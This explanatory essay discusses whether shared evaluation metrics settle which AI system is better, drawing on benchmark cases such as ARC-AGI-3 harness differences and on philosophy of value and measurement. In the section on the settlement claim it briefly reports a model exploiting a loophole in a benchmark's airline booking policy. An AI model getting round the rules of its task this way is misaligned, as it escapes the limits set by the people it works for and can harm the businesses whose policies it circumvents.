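# Do shared evaluation metrics settle which AI system is better, or move the value judgement into the metric?

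## Metrics, comparisons and the two claims in dispute

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour on a test into a number. Researchers use metrics to show that a new method improves on an older one, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to assess what a system can do. People who disagree about which of two systems is better often hope to settle the matter by giving both the same test and comparing their scores on a metric everyone accepts. Critics reply that somebody first had to decide what the test would count, and that the original disagreement remains in that decision.

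### How people compare two systems

A comparison starts with a set of tasks, each with a defined input and a criterion for success. Each system attempts every task, often several times, because a language model's output varies from run to run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt a "trial" and the code, AI model or person that marks it a "grader". The metric combines the marks into a score, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by score.

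A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems under the same conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a learning problem, which specifies what the system has to predict; a standard dataset, divided into a training set and an evaluation set; an evaluation metric; and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to identify the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of correct answers on the evaluation set. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved. Most datasets for testing modern models have no training set, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds to the definition that a research community adopts the pairing of data and metric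 as its common framework.

Suppose a bookkeeper wants an AI system to read the amount due from suppliers' invoices. She photographs ten invoices, writes down the correct amounts, and tests two systems, Alder and Birch. Alder reads nine invoices correctly but reads the tenth, which is for 1,000 euros, as 100 euros. Birch reads seven correctly and is off by 10 euros on each of the other three.

| | Alder | Birch |
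|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of amounts exactly right) | 90% | 70% |
| Mean error (average distance from the right amount) | 90 euros | 3 euros |

The ten invoices, their correct amounts and one of these scoring rules form a small benchmark. Accuracy and mean error are two metrics. The harness is the software around the model during the test. In this example, it passes on the photograph with an instruction and may let the model enlarge part of the picture. The construct is the quality the bookkeeper wants to measure, which is reliability in reading invoices. She can only infer it from performance on the tasks. Her purpose is to pay suppliers what she owes them.

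Both rows of the table describe the same twenty answers, and they put the systems in opposite orders. The formula that Freiesleben and Zezulka give for a benchmark score shows where the difference comes from:

score = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of tasks, xᵢ is an invoice, f(xᵢ) is the system's reading of it, yᵢ is the correct amount, and ℓ is the rule for scoring how bad a mistake is. If ℓ is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for any other, the formula gives the error rate, which is 10% for Alder and 30% for Birch. If ℓ is the gap in euros between the reading and the correct amount, the formula gives the mean error. The invoices, readings and correct amounts are the same in both cases.

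The harness can matter as much as the metric. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles in unfamiliar environments, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models on two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model has chosen to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. A widely repeated comparison then set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the site's own earlier coverage, pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The mismatch was serious because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings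 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already credited a large gain to retained reasoning and compaction. People who say they share a metric therefore also need to share the tasks and the harness, or at least know how the harnesses differ.

### The settlement claim

The settlement claim is that once people share a metric, which system is better becomes a question of fact. It contains two assertions that need separate evidence. The first is that anyone who runs the test properly will find the same system ahead. The second is that the system with the better score is better in the sense that people were arguing about.

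The claim about scores has strong support. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which a benchmark score estimates how a system would do, on average, on new cases of the same kind. The evaluation data must be independent of the system (it must not have trained on them), the cases must be a random sample from one population, and there must be enough of them. Ten invoices are too few, but a thousand might be enough. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that the average score on the sample will tend to be close to the system's expected score, and it is a factual matter which of two systems has the lower expected error on that problem.

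Inferring that a system is better from its better score requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. The last inference on their list is a decision to use a system's scores for some purpose. This decision requires, among other things, that the decision rule reflect utility, meaning how good or bad the outcomes are, which no amount of test data can establish.

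The settlement claim would gain support if people who disagreed about the systems accepted the result once they had accepted the metric, or if the systems ranked in the same order under every metric that anyone has good reason to propose. Something close to the second happens with ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the order of models is largely consistent across several ways of counting a correct answer. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset from scratch, scores fell by about 11% to 14% but the models kept their order.

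A case where people agree on the score but still have grounds to dispute which result is better would count against the claim. Anthropic describes one. Under the written criterion, its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the τ2-bench benchmark because it found a loophole in the booking policy, yet Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. Anthropic was judging its own model, and an airline might take a different view of customers who use loopholes. That possibility strengthens the example, because people could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it did well.

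### The relocation claim

The relocation claim is that sharing a metric moves the value judgement into the choice and design of the metric. A value judgement is a judgement about what matters, or how much, that the test data alone cannot decide. A choice is value-laden if it rests partly on such a judgement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) states this position directly, saying that adopting any metric means deciding what is good enough, which errors matter, and to whom.

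Common metrics lend some support to the claim that shared metrics move the value judgement into the metric. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Most of the frequently used metrics were somewhat insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy, for instance, gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss. That may suit a researcher comparing learning algorithms, but in an application one of the two errors can do far more harm. The sample ends in 2021, so it cannot show what evaluators do now.

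Every measurement involves choices, so the relocation claim would be trivially true if any choice counted as evidence for it. Stronger evidence is a case in which two people know the same facts about the systems but care about different things, each therefore has reason to prefer a different metric, and the two metrics rank the systems in opposite orders. In the invoice example, a bookkeeper who spends half an hour on every wrong payment, whatever its size, has reason to prefer accuracy and therefore Alder, while a supplier who cannot afford to wait for a missing 900 euros has reason to prefer mean error and therefore Birch.

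Once the bookkeeper has said that she wants to spend as little time as possible on corrections, it is a factual question which metric best predicts the time she will spend. Cases like this, in which an agreed purpose fixes the metric, count against the claim that the value judgement sits in the metric. A defender of relocation can answer that the judgement has moved one step further back, to the decision to count the bookkeeper's hours and leave out the supplier's cash flow. This seems right about the example, but it means that people who already share a purpose may have little left to disagree about in the metric.

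### A strong and a modest version

The claim that metrics relocate the value judgement can mean two things. The strong thesis is that no comparison between AI systems is objective. The modest thesis is that every comparison depends on a choice that the data do not determine. Arguments for the modest thesis are easily mistaken for arguments for the strong one, and people who refute the strong one may think they have refuted both.

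A result can be relative to a choice and still be objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of the Eiffel Tower. The claim that the tower is 324 metres tall is true relative to a unit of length and to conventions about instruments, but its truth does not depend on who measures the tower. Similarly, Alder's 90% is relative to a scoring rule but does not depend on who applies the rule.

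The comparison with length is limited, because changing from metres to feet doesn't change which building is taller, while changing from accuracy to mean error can change which system wins. Economic indicators are a closer parallel. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Julian Reiss's argument that a consumer-price index rests on the assumption that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, and that a country counts as richer in national income figures when it buys and sells services that other countries provide through the state or within households. Even when statisticians calculate such figures carefully, people can reasonably dispute what the figures leave out.

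### Three senses of "objective"

Whether the strong thesis is true depends on what "objective" means. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, separates eight senses of the word and argues that none of them reduces to another. Three of them matter most for metrics:

- Concordant objectivity: competent observers agree on the result.
- Procedural objectivity: the procedure leaves no room for personal discretion, so the same result follows whoever carries it out.
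- Value-free objectivity: no value judgement plays any part in the reasoning.

People can agree without following a procedure. If five experienced clerks look at a smudged invoice and all read 340 euros, their reading has concordant objectivity even though they used no rulebook. Douglas thinks such agreement is in one way more impressive than agreement reached by a procedure, because the clerks had more opportunities to differ.

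A procedure does not keep values out either. Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice exam, where every marker using the answer key reaches the same total without having to judge any answer. She writes that the values "are encoded in the processes themselves". They can enter through the choice of inputs, since a rigid rule excludes details that might matter in a particular case. They can also enter through thresholds, since someone has to decide where to draw the line between outcomes.

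If the bookkeeper counts any reading within 10 euros of the right amount as correct, Birch scores 100% and Alder still scores 90%, so Birch replaces Alder as the more accurate system. Two assistants who mark the readings separately will agree on every mark under either the strict or the tolerant rule, and neither has any discretion. The metric is objective in the concordant and the procedural sense whichever rule she picks, but her choice between the rules still rests on a judgement about whether small errors matter.

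In those two senses, then, the strong thesis is false of any well-run benchmark with a mechanical scoring rule. In the value-free sense it may well be true, but there it adds little to the modest thesis. (Douglas herself rejects the value-free ideal, the view that social and ethical values have no place in the internal stages of scientific reasoning.)

A value judgement in a metric is also different from bias in favour of one system. Douglas lists another sense of objectivity, detached objectivity, which forbids people to substitute their wishes for evidence. The bookkeeper breaks this rule if she sets the tolerance at 10 euros because she knows Birch will then win, but not if she sets it there because her suppliers do not mind small discrepancies. In the second case she makes a value judgement without distorting anything. Douglas adds that setting up a fixed procedure may make the values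 in it more apparent. Moving the value judgement into the metric might therefore help even someone who wanted the metric to settle which system is better, because a written tolerance of 10 euros is easier to argue over than two people's general impressions of Alder and Birch.

### Where choices enter

Choices can enter a comparison at four steps, beginning with the purpose. Hutchinson and colleagues compare the question "Is this a good ML [machine learning] model?" with "Is this a good glass?". A glass for a toddler should not break, while a glass for serving wine to one's boss should impress. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. In its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it advises evaluators to settle why they are testing before anything else, because the purpose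 "shapes every decision that follows". For example, a firm that uses AI to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about keeping out unqualified ones.

The evaluator next chooses what to measure. The bookkeeper could test how well a system reads printed invoices, how well it reads both printed and handwritten ones, or whether it notices a fraudulent one. Each of these is a different construct, and a test has construct validity if its tasks capture the construct it is meant to measure. NIST, the United States standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and warns that evaluators may not make clear which they are estimating. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared.

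A score depends on how the test is run as well as how the outputs are marked. The International Network advises evaluators always to mark different models' outputs by the same criteria, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. A prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Evaluators also have to decide how to score repeated attempts. If a system succeeds on 75% of attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends measuring success in at least one attempt for tools where a single good answer is enough, and success in every attempt for products whose users expect the same reliability each time.

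The last step is to combine scores. If Birch costs twice as much as Alder, or does better on printed invoices and worse on handwritten ones, the bookkeeper has several numbers for each system and needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns them into one ranking. A plain average of the printed and handwritten scores gives both kinds equal weight, even if only one in fifty of her invoices is handwritten.

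## Naming the purpose of the comparison

In September 2026, whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better depended on the test. In OpenAI's own table, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% to Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, when the models could use tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran both on a fixed budget on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 solved none.

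Both results have weaknesses. The exam scores are comparable only if the two models had similar tools. The Erdős result could be due to chance, because if the models were equally able and the problems about equally hard, both solutions would come from the same model about half the time. But even if both results hold up, they do not contradict each other. Someone who wants answers to hard academic questions has reason to choose Fable 5.1, and a mathematician stuck on an unsolved problem has reason to choose Astra. Artificial Analysis's composite index had the two level at 53 that month, which helps neither person choose. Several philosophers have argued that the question of which is simply better has no answer until someone says what the model should be better at or for.

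### Why "better" is incomplete

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) distinguishes predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "big". "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big", because a flea is an animal, and it would then follow that a big flea is a big animal. Geach argues that "good" is always attributive. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. Nobody could establish that it is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

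For Geach, the qualities that make a thing good depend on what kind of thing it is, not on anyone's preferences. He compares "good" with "square of". No single number can be multiplied by every number to give its square, yet each number has only one square. Similarly, a good knife needs different qualities from a good stomach, but the kind of thing determines which qualities those are. Geach was arguing against Oxford philosophers who held that to call something good is mainly to commend it. He answers that one can call a man a good burglar without recommending him to anybody. This part of his argument supports the settlement claim, since it treats "a good X" as a description that can be true or false.

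Whether the name for a kind of AI system supplies a standard for judging it depends on the noun. Geach says that a person who does not know what hygrometers are for (they measure humidity) does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so does not know what "good hygrometer" means. "Thing" and "event", by contrast, are too empty to convey any standard of goodness. "Invoice reader" is a noun like "hygrometer". "AI system" seems closer to "thing", because someone can understand the phrase without knowing whether to test for translating contracts or for proving theorems. "Coding assistant" is somewhere in between.

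Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, reaches a similar conclusion by listing what people mean when they call something good. They may mean that it is good of its kind, good for making cheesecake, good for Alfred, good at chess, or good to taste. These are not all cases of one property, because if they were, it would make sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate. A single system can also be good in one way and bad in another. For example, a companion chatbot might be good at keeping people talking but bad for some of them.

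One objection is that people sometimes call a thing bad without placing it in any kind. Someone who says that a program for writing phishing emails is a bad thing to have around doesn't mean that it writes them badly. Thomson could reply that the speaker still means bad in some way, most likely bad for the people the emails defraud. That reply may not satisfy every moral philosopher, but it seems good enough for choosing between two systems, because we can always ask which is worse for whom.

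Chang argues in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values that a comparison must be made with respect to some value. The full form of "x is better than y" is "x is better than y with respect to V", and she calls V the covering value. "Greater than" has the same structure, since one stick can be greater than another in length or mass but cannot be simply greater. Comparisons that sounded hopeless become easy once someone supplies the covering value. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy.

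Most covering values have parts, which Chang calls contributory values. In her example, the judge of a piano competition awards the prize for musical talent to Anastice over Beatrice. The judge can't justify this to Beatrice by saying that Anastice's phrasing was delightful, because Beatrice's may have been more so. Even better phrasing would not be enough, since phrasing is only one part of talent and Beatrice may have been stronger in the others. Similarly, a higher score on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't show that an AI system is the better research assistant, because the exam tests only part of what makes a research assistant good.

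Chang also describes someone who wants the more enjoyable evening and has to choose between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. They cannot tell how much they will enjoy the concert, so they decide by novelty instead. The choice may be justified, but only as a choice of the more novel evening. A firm makes the same switch, perhaps without noticing, when it wants the system its customers will find most helpful, has no way to measure that, and buys the one with the higher exam score.

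Naming a covering value does not guarantee that one option will be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of two careers that are comparable for financial stability but perhaps not for sense of purpose. Chang doubts that any two alternatives are truly incomparable, and proposes that some are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) also argues that a choice is justified by how the alternatives compare with respect to what matters in it. If she is right, a buyer who cannot say what matters cannot justify choosing Astra over Fable 5.1, whatever their scores.

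### Adequate for what, and in whose hands

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has worked out what it takes for a tool to suit a purpose. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, is mainly concerned with scientific models, such as computer simulations of the climate, but means her definitions to cover other tools as well. She understands a purpose as a goal, and defines adequacy for it in two ways:

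- Adequacy in an instance: a tool is adequate for purpose P in one particular use if and only if using it on that occasion achieves P.
- Adequacy in a context: a tool is adequate for P in a type of use C if and only if, in uses of that type, the user is very likely to achieve P.

If Alder reads Monday's invoice correctly, it was adequate for paying that supplier, even if it would have misread the next ten. But the bookkeeper deciding which system to buy has new invoices every week, and so needs to know about adequacy in a context. In the Erdős result, if Astra's two solutions are correct, it was adequate on two occasions, but that does not show that a mathematician who brings it another open problem is likely to get a solution. A mathematician may not mind, because a problem needs solving only once.

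Parker adds a graded notion, fitness, for goals that people can achieve to different degrees. The evaluator ranks the possible outcomes from the minimum acceptable to the most anyone wants. The higher the outcome a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. Suppose one system almost always reads at least 95 invoices in a hundred correctly, and another almost always reads at least 90. The first system is fitter for reading invoices, although both may be adequate.

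A comparison of fitness requires the same ranking of outcomes for both tools, but Parker does not require the same context of use. So in the dispute about harnesses, whether a difference in harness makes a comparison unfair depends on the comparison's purpose. A firm that wants to know what it can get done may reasonably compare one model in a harness built for it with another in a plain one, if it would actually use those set-ups. The same comparison would mislead a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better.

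Parker's main point is that adequacy depends on five things jointly: the target (whatever the model represents), the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. In the invoice example they might look like this:

| | In the bookkeeper's case | How a capable system could still fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The amounts due on her invoices | Her suppliers write by hand, and it reads only print well |
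| User | A bookkeeper who does not program | It returns its readings in a format she cannot open |
| Method | She compares each reading with the original order | Its errors are too small for her to notice |
| Circumstances | Photographs taken in a dim storeroom | It needs sharp scans |
| Goal | Paying suppliers what she owes them | It reads the invoice total when she has already paid a deposit |

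The word "jointly" matters because a change in one row can alter what the system needs to be like in another. Parker's example is a predictive model with a simplification that amplifies the usual errors in its starting data. The same model might predict well for scientists who estimate those data differently. Similarly, suppose the bookkeeper compares every reading with the original order and corrects any that is more than 50 euros out. She catches Alder's one large mistake and none of Birch's three small ones. After her check, Alder's mean error is zero and Birch's is still 3 euros. The supplier who preferred Birch for its smaller mean error now has reason to prefer Alder, although neither system has changed and he still cares about the same metric.

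An evaluator who tested the systems without her check would have got the order wrong for both of them. Parker distinguishes direct tests, which sample the uses the evaluator cares about, from indirect tests, which examine a tool under other conditions and allow for the difference. Indirect tests are often the only option. For example, scientists don't want to wait for a nuclear reactor accident to find out whether a computer model predicts how radioactive material would spread, so they test the model on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are weaker evidence that the model will work at the reactor. A public benchmark is an indirect test for nearly everyone who consults it, so users have to work out how much their own use differs from what the benchmark tested.

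This is demanding, and Parker considers whether it is too demanding to be useful. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised this worry about climate models, because evaluators can seldom tell whether a model will predict long-term changes within a given margin of error. He proposed that they ask instead whether its results show real possibilities. Parker replies that showing real possibilities is itself a purpose, though an easier one, and that evaluators who can't show a model is adequate for their original purpose can often look for a related one. This advice is sensible, but following it can also lead to the wine-glass concert. If the bookkeeper doesn't trust a system to pay suppliers, she can still use it as a second check, as long as she remembers that this is what she tested it for.

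Parker also answers the complaint that her view blames a model for its users' failings. She replies that a model that fails with one user and method is inadequate for that context of use but may be adequate in many others. In a later handbook chapter, *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists fitness for purpose as one of several conceptions of model quality, alongside accurate representation and relevant similarity. Someone could therefore reject fitness for purpose as a general account of quality and still use it to choose a system.

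### When designers and users want different things

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued in 2020 that leaderboards in language processing reward something other than what practitioners need. They borrowed the idea of utility from economics and treated both leaderboards and practitioners as consumers of models. Size, energy use and slowness make a model less useful to a practitioner but don't lower its place on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone. Practitioners also benefit from any gain in accuracy, while a gain affects the leaderboard only if it changes the ranking. A slightly more accurate model that costs ten times as much to run could take first place and still be a worse choice for most readers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to report size, energy use and speed as well, so that readers could estimate a model's value to themselves.

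Their proposal would help people who care about different qualities. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* (2026) describes a disagreement that can persist even when everyone cares about the same quality and looks at the same number. Machine-learning researchers say that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress, while policy researchers say that a benchmark score certifies almost nothing about fitness for a real setting. Koyejo thinks both are right, because machine-learning researchers use the score as a compass, to tell whether a change is an improvement, and policy researchers want a certificate that a system is ready for use.

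The two uses require different evidence. A benchmark works as a compass if better systems usually score higher, even if the scores are inflated. Koyejo's example is ImageNet, where models scored lower on a rebuilt version of the test but kept their order. The benchmark had ranked them reliably, even though its scores were not a reliable measure of their level. He warns against generalising from this, because the rebuilt test was a fresh sample of the same task. The order may not hold when some developers have trained their models for the test much more than others have. For a benchmark to work as a certificate, the score itself must be meaningful. In Parker's terms, a compass supports a judgement of relative fitness, while a certificate supports a judgement that a system is adequate in a context. A law firm can learn from Fable 5.1's 65.0% and Astra's 57.2% which system did better on the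 exam, but not whether either is good enough to check its contracts.

Koyejo also points out that who is harmed by a mistake depends on what the comparison is for. A research team that misreads the metric guiding its work wastes a training run. When a system that is not ready passes a certifying test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the testing. A company can limit the damage by piloting the system before committing to it. A regulator has less room for private trial and error, needs evidence that others can compare and contest, and faces developers who will optimise for whatever threshold it writes into a rule. It therefore has reason to ask for stronger evidence than a research team would, even if the two agree about what the test measures and which system did better.

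Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with practitioners who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models with one another. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, while people in product development and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, because the tests did not have well-defined targets or reflect real use. This pattern fits the distinction, although what people say about their decisions in interviews may differ from how they make them.

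In 2021, Parker and Alisa Bokulich extended Parker's view from scientific models to data models, the processed datasets that scientists work with. Wallis objects in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026) that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating data when some people generate the data and others use them. Wallis's example comes from research on microbial communities. The objection is plausible, because people who do not know what others will do with their dataset have no particular purpose to check it against.

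Benchmark designers often choose a test's questions and marking rule before they know that a law firm, a ministry or a rival laboratory will cite the result, or what it will be used to decide. The user knows what she is deciding but not how the test was built. If the designers keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, she cannot check whether they resemble her own work.

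The objection applies only in part. It shows that designers often cannot carry out the evaluation alone, but Parker's definitions do not require them to. Where the designers publish the tasks and the individual answers, a user can discard tasks that are irrelevant to her and score the rest by her own rule, as the bookkeeper did when she marked the same twenty readings in two ways. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest that policymakers who receive a score from somebody else ask exactly what the claim is, what the evaluators actually tested, and whether the two match. Bringing designer and user together does not always solve the problem either. The people in product and policy whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed often found even benchmarks built in-house for a specific task inadequate. The designers of those benchmarks could have asked what the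 test was for, so the separation between designer and user cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a stated purpose leaves open

A defender of the settlement claim can accept all of this and reply that once people state their purpose, the rest is a matter of fact. Thomson's discussion of fountain pens supports this reply. A good fountain pen is one that serves the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens. It must be sturdy, hold enough ink for several pages, and not leak or tear the paper. People routinely find out whether a pen meets these conditions. Thomson concludes that there is no general, unbridgeable gap between facts and values of the kind that many philosophers have supposed.

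The reply also works for some problems much harder than comparing pens. One of Parker's examples is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above a set level at particular places on the coast within 48 hours. She specifies who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. Even people with little else in common could use its record to agree on whether it is adequate for that purpose.

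Thomson can speak of the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens because most of them want to write. General-purpose AI systems such as Astra and Fable 5.1 have users with more varied purposes, including mathematicians, programmers and law firms. Even one group's purpose may be unclear, because, as Parker notes, people often state purposes in ways that permit several interpretations. What counts as explaining how a drug works, for example, depends on one's view of explanation, so the evaluator first has to establish what would count as success. Similarly, "helping mathematicians with open problems" could mean producing a correct proof or producing one that a mathematician can learn from, and doing so within Epoch's budget or one ten times as large.

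The bookkeeper's purpose looked safer, because she wanted to spend as little time as possible on corrections, and time is easy to measure. Suppose she tries both systems for long enough to see the pattern of their mistakes. She spends four hours every month correcting Birch's. Correcting Alder's takes two hours in nine months out of ten, and twelve hours in the other month, when a large supplier has changed the layout of its invoices.

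| What "as little time as possible" could mean | Alder | Birch | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least time in an average month | 3 hours | 4 hours | Alder |
| Lowest limit that she stays within in 90% of months | 2 hours | 4 hours | Alder |
| Lowest limit that she stays within in 95% of months | 12 hours | 4 hours | Birch |

She has stated her purpose and has all the facts, but the ranking still depends on how she interprets that purpose. The last two rows both use Parker's definition of fitness, which is based on the outcome a tool almost always delivers, and differ only in what "almost always" means. Parker deliberately leaves this open, noting in a footnote that the required likelihood can vary with, among other things, how important it is to achieve the goal. How important it is that the bookkeeper never has a twelve-hour month is a value judgement, which she can't settle by observing Alder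 further.

Some of these gaps can be filled by asking. If the bookkeeper has a fixed deadline at the end of each month and forgot to mention it, what she meant is a fact about her, and the reply still holds. But she may never have thought about bad months, in which case she has no earlier intention to discover and has to decide now how much she minds them. Thomson acknowledges a similar limit when she discusses what is good for a person. Hot lemonade is very likely good for Alfred's sore throat, unless he also has an ulcer. When the question is which career would be good for him, we may be unable to attach weights to the various considerations, although not everything counts as one.

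The reply also assumes that the parties share a purpose. The bookkeeper and her supplier do not, and stating more precisely what each wants may only make their disagreement clearer. Lusk and Elliott's *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (2022) proposes that scientific assessment should openly accommodate such practical goals, which would at least show each party whose goal a test serves.

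Nobody needs to spell out a purpose completely. It only has to be specific enough that every remaining reading puts the systems in the same order. If Alder had taken two hours every month, it would have won on all three rows, and the bookkeeper could have left her attitude to bad months undecided. Mathematicians could likewise leave open what they mean by help with open problems if one model were ahead on every version of it, but two solved problems on a single budget are too few to show that Astra is.

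## Turning a purpose into something measurable

The bookkeeper's purpose is easy to measure because she can record the hours she spends on corrections. Many people who compare AI systems care about qualities that can't be measured directly, such as reasoning ability. Before anyone can rank two systems by reasoning ability, somebody has to decide what the term covers, which tasks require it, and how to score the answers.

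### From "reasoning" to a number

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which applies ideas about measurement from the social sciences to computing, begins with the examples of height and socioeconomic status. Anyone can check height with a tape measure, but socioeconomic status is a construct that researchers have to infer from things they can observe, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach call the statistical link between the construct and the observations a measurement model, and every model contains assumptions. A researcher who uses income alone, for example, assumes that a retired judge on a small pension has low status. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the capabilities of language models in the same class as socioeconomic status, because nobody can measure them as directly as height.

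GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, is a convenient example of the steps involved. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break it down into a phenomenon (their word for the construct), a task and a metric:

| Step | What GSM8K's designers chose | What someone else might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Reasoning in general, including about contracts or evidence |
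| Tasks | Word problems from school mathematics, with short answers | Proofs, or problems with a missing fact that the system has to notice |
| Number | Share of final answers that match exactly | Marks for each correct step |

Any of these choices can change which system ranks first. A system that sets out the right steps but gets the final calculation wrong scores zero under exact matching. It might rank first if each correct step earned marks.

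The tasks also call for abilities outside the construct. To solve a word problem, a model has to understand the text and do the arithmetic as well as reason. GSM8K's designers therefore gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would go further and let models answer with an expression for the scoring software to calculate, because otherwise scores will depend on which evaluators supply a calculator. A related problem arises with questions borrowed from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

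Only some of these choices are value judgements. If everyone agrees that arithmetic slips should not count against reasoning, it is a factual question whether a calculator removes their effect. Whether to give marks for steps is a value judgement, because a teacher who wants worked solutions for her pupils has reason to care about the steps, while an engineer who needs only the result may not.

### Evidence that a test measures its construct

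Construct validity comes in degrees and depends on how people use the score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, summarises the kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Four of them are especially relevant to benchmarks:

- Content validity: the tasks cover all the relevant aspects of the construct.
- Convergent validity: the scores correlate with other measurements of the same construct.
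- Discriminant validity: the scores do not mainly track some other construct.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict observable things that ought to go with the construct.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing for using such evidence. The evaluator states the conclusion she wants to draw, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

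Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate at classifying images in general. One condition is that the metric reflects success at the task. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses, which made some sense because roughly 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. But if the official label for a photograph of a dog sitting in a street is "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as wrong. Partly for this reason, they limit the conclusion to how models rank. Rankings on ImageNet are much more consistent with those on other image benchmarks than error rates are.

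According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a conclusion about reasoning also requires a theory of what reasoning is and how it shows in behaviour, and nobody yet has a tested theory of this kind for language models. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a test leaves out part of reasoning or measures something irrelevant to it.

Researchers can still check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same quality rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the quality their designers said they measured. After excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems, they calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. If the designers are right, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. In a subset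 of the benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement better than being meant to measure the same quality did.

One benchmark in the set, BBQ, tests for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ordered the models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. A developer who reports only this score may therefore be presenting reasoning ability as fairness.

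The overlap between reasoning and knowledge does not show that they are the same quality, just as arm length and leg length are different things even though they tend to go together. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests. For someone who only wants a ranking, the overlap is somewhat reassuring, because it may matter little whether she picks a test of reasoning or of knowledge. It does not help someone who wants to know why one model is ahead. The reassurance also does not extend to safety benchmarks, where tests of the same concept often agreed only weakly.

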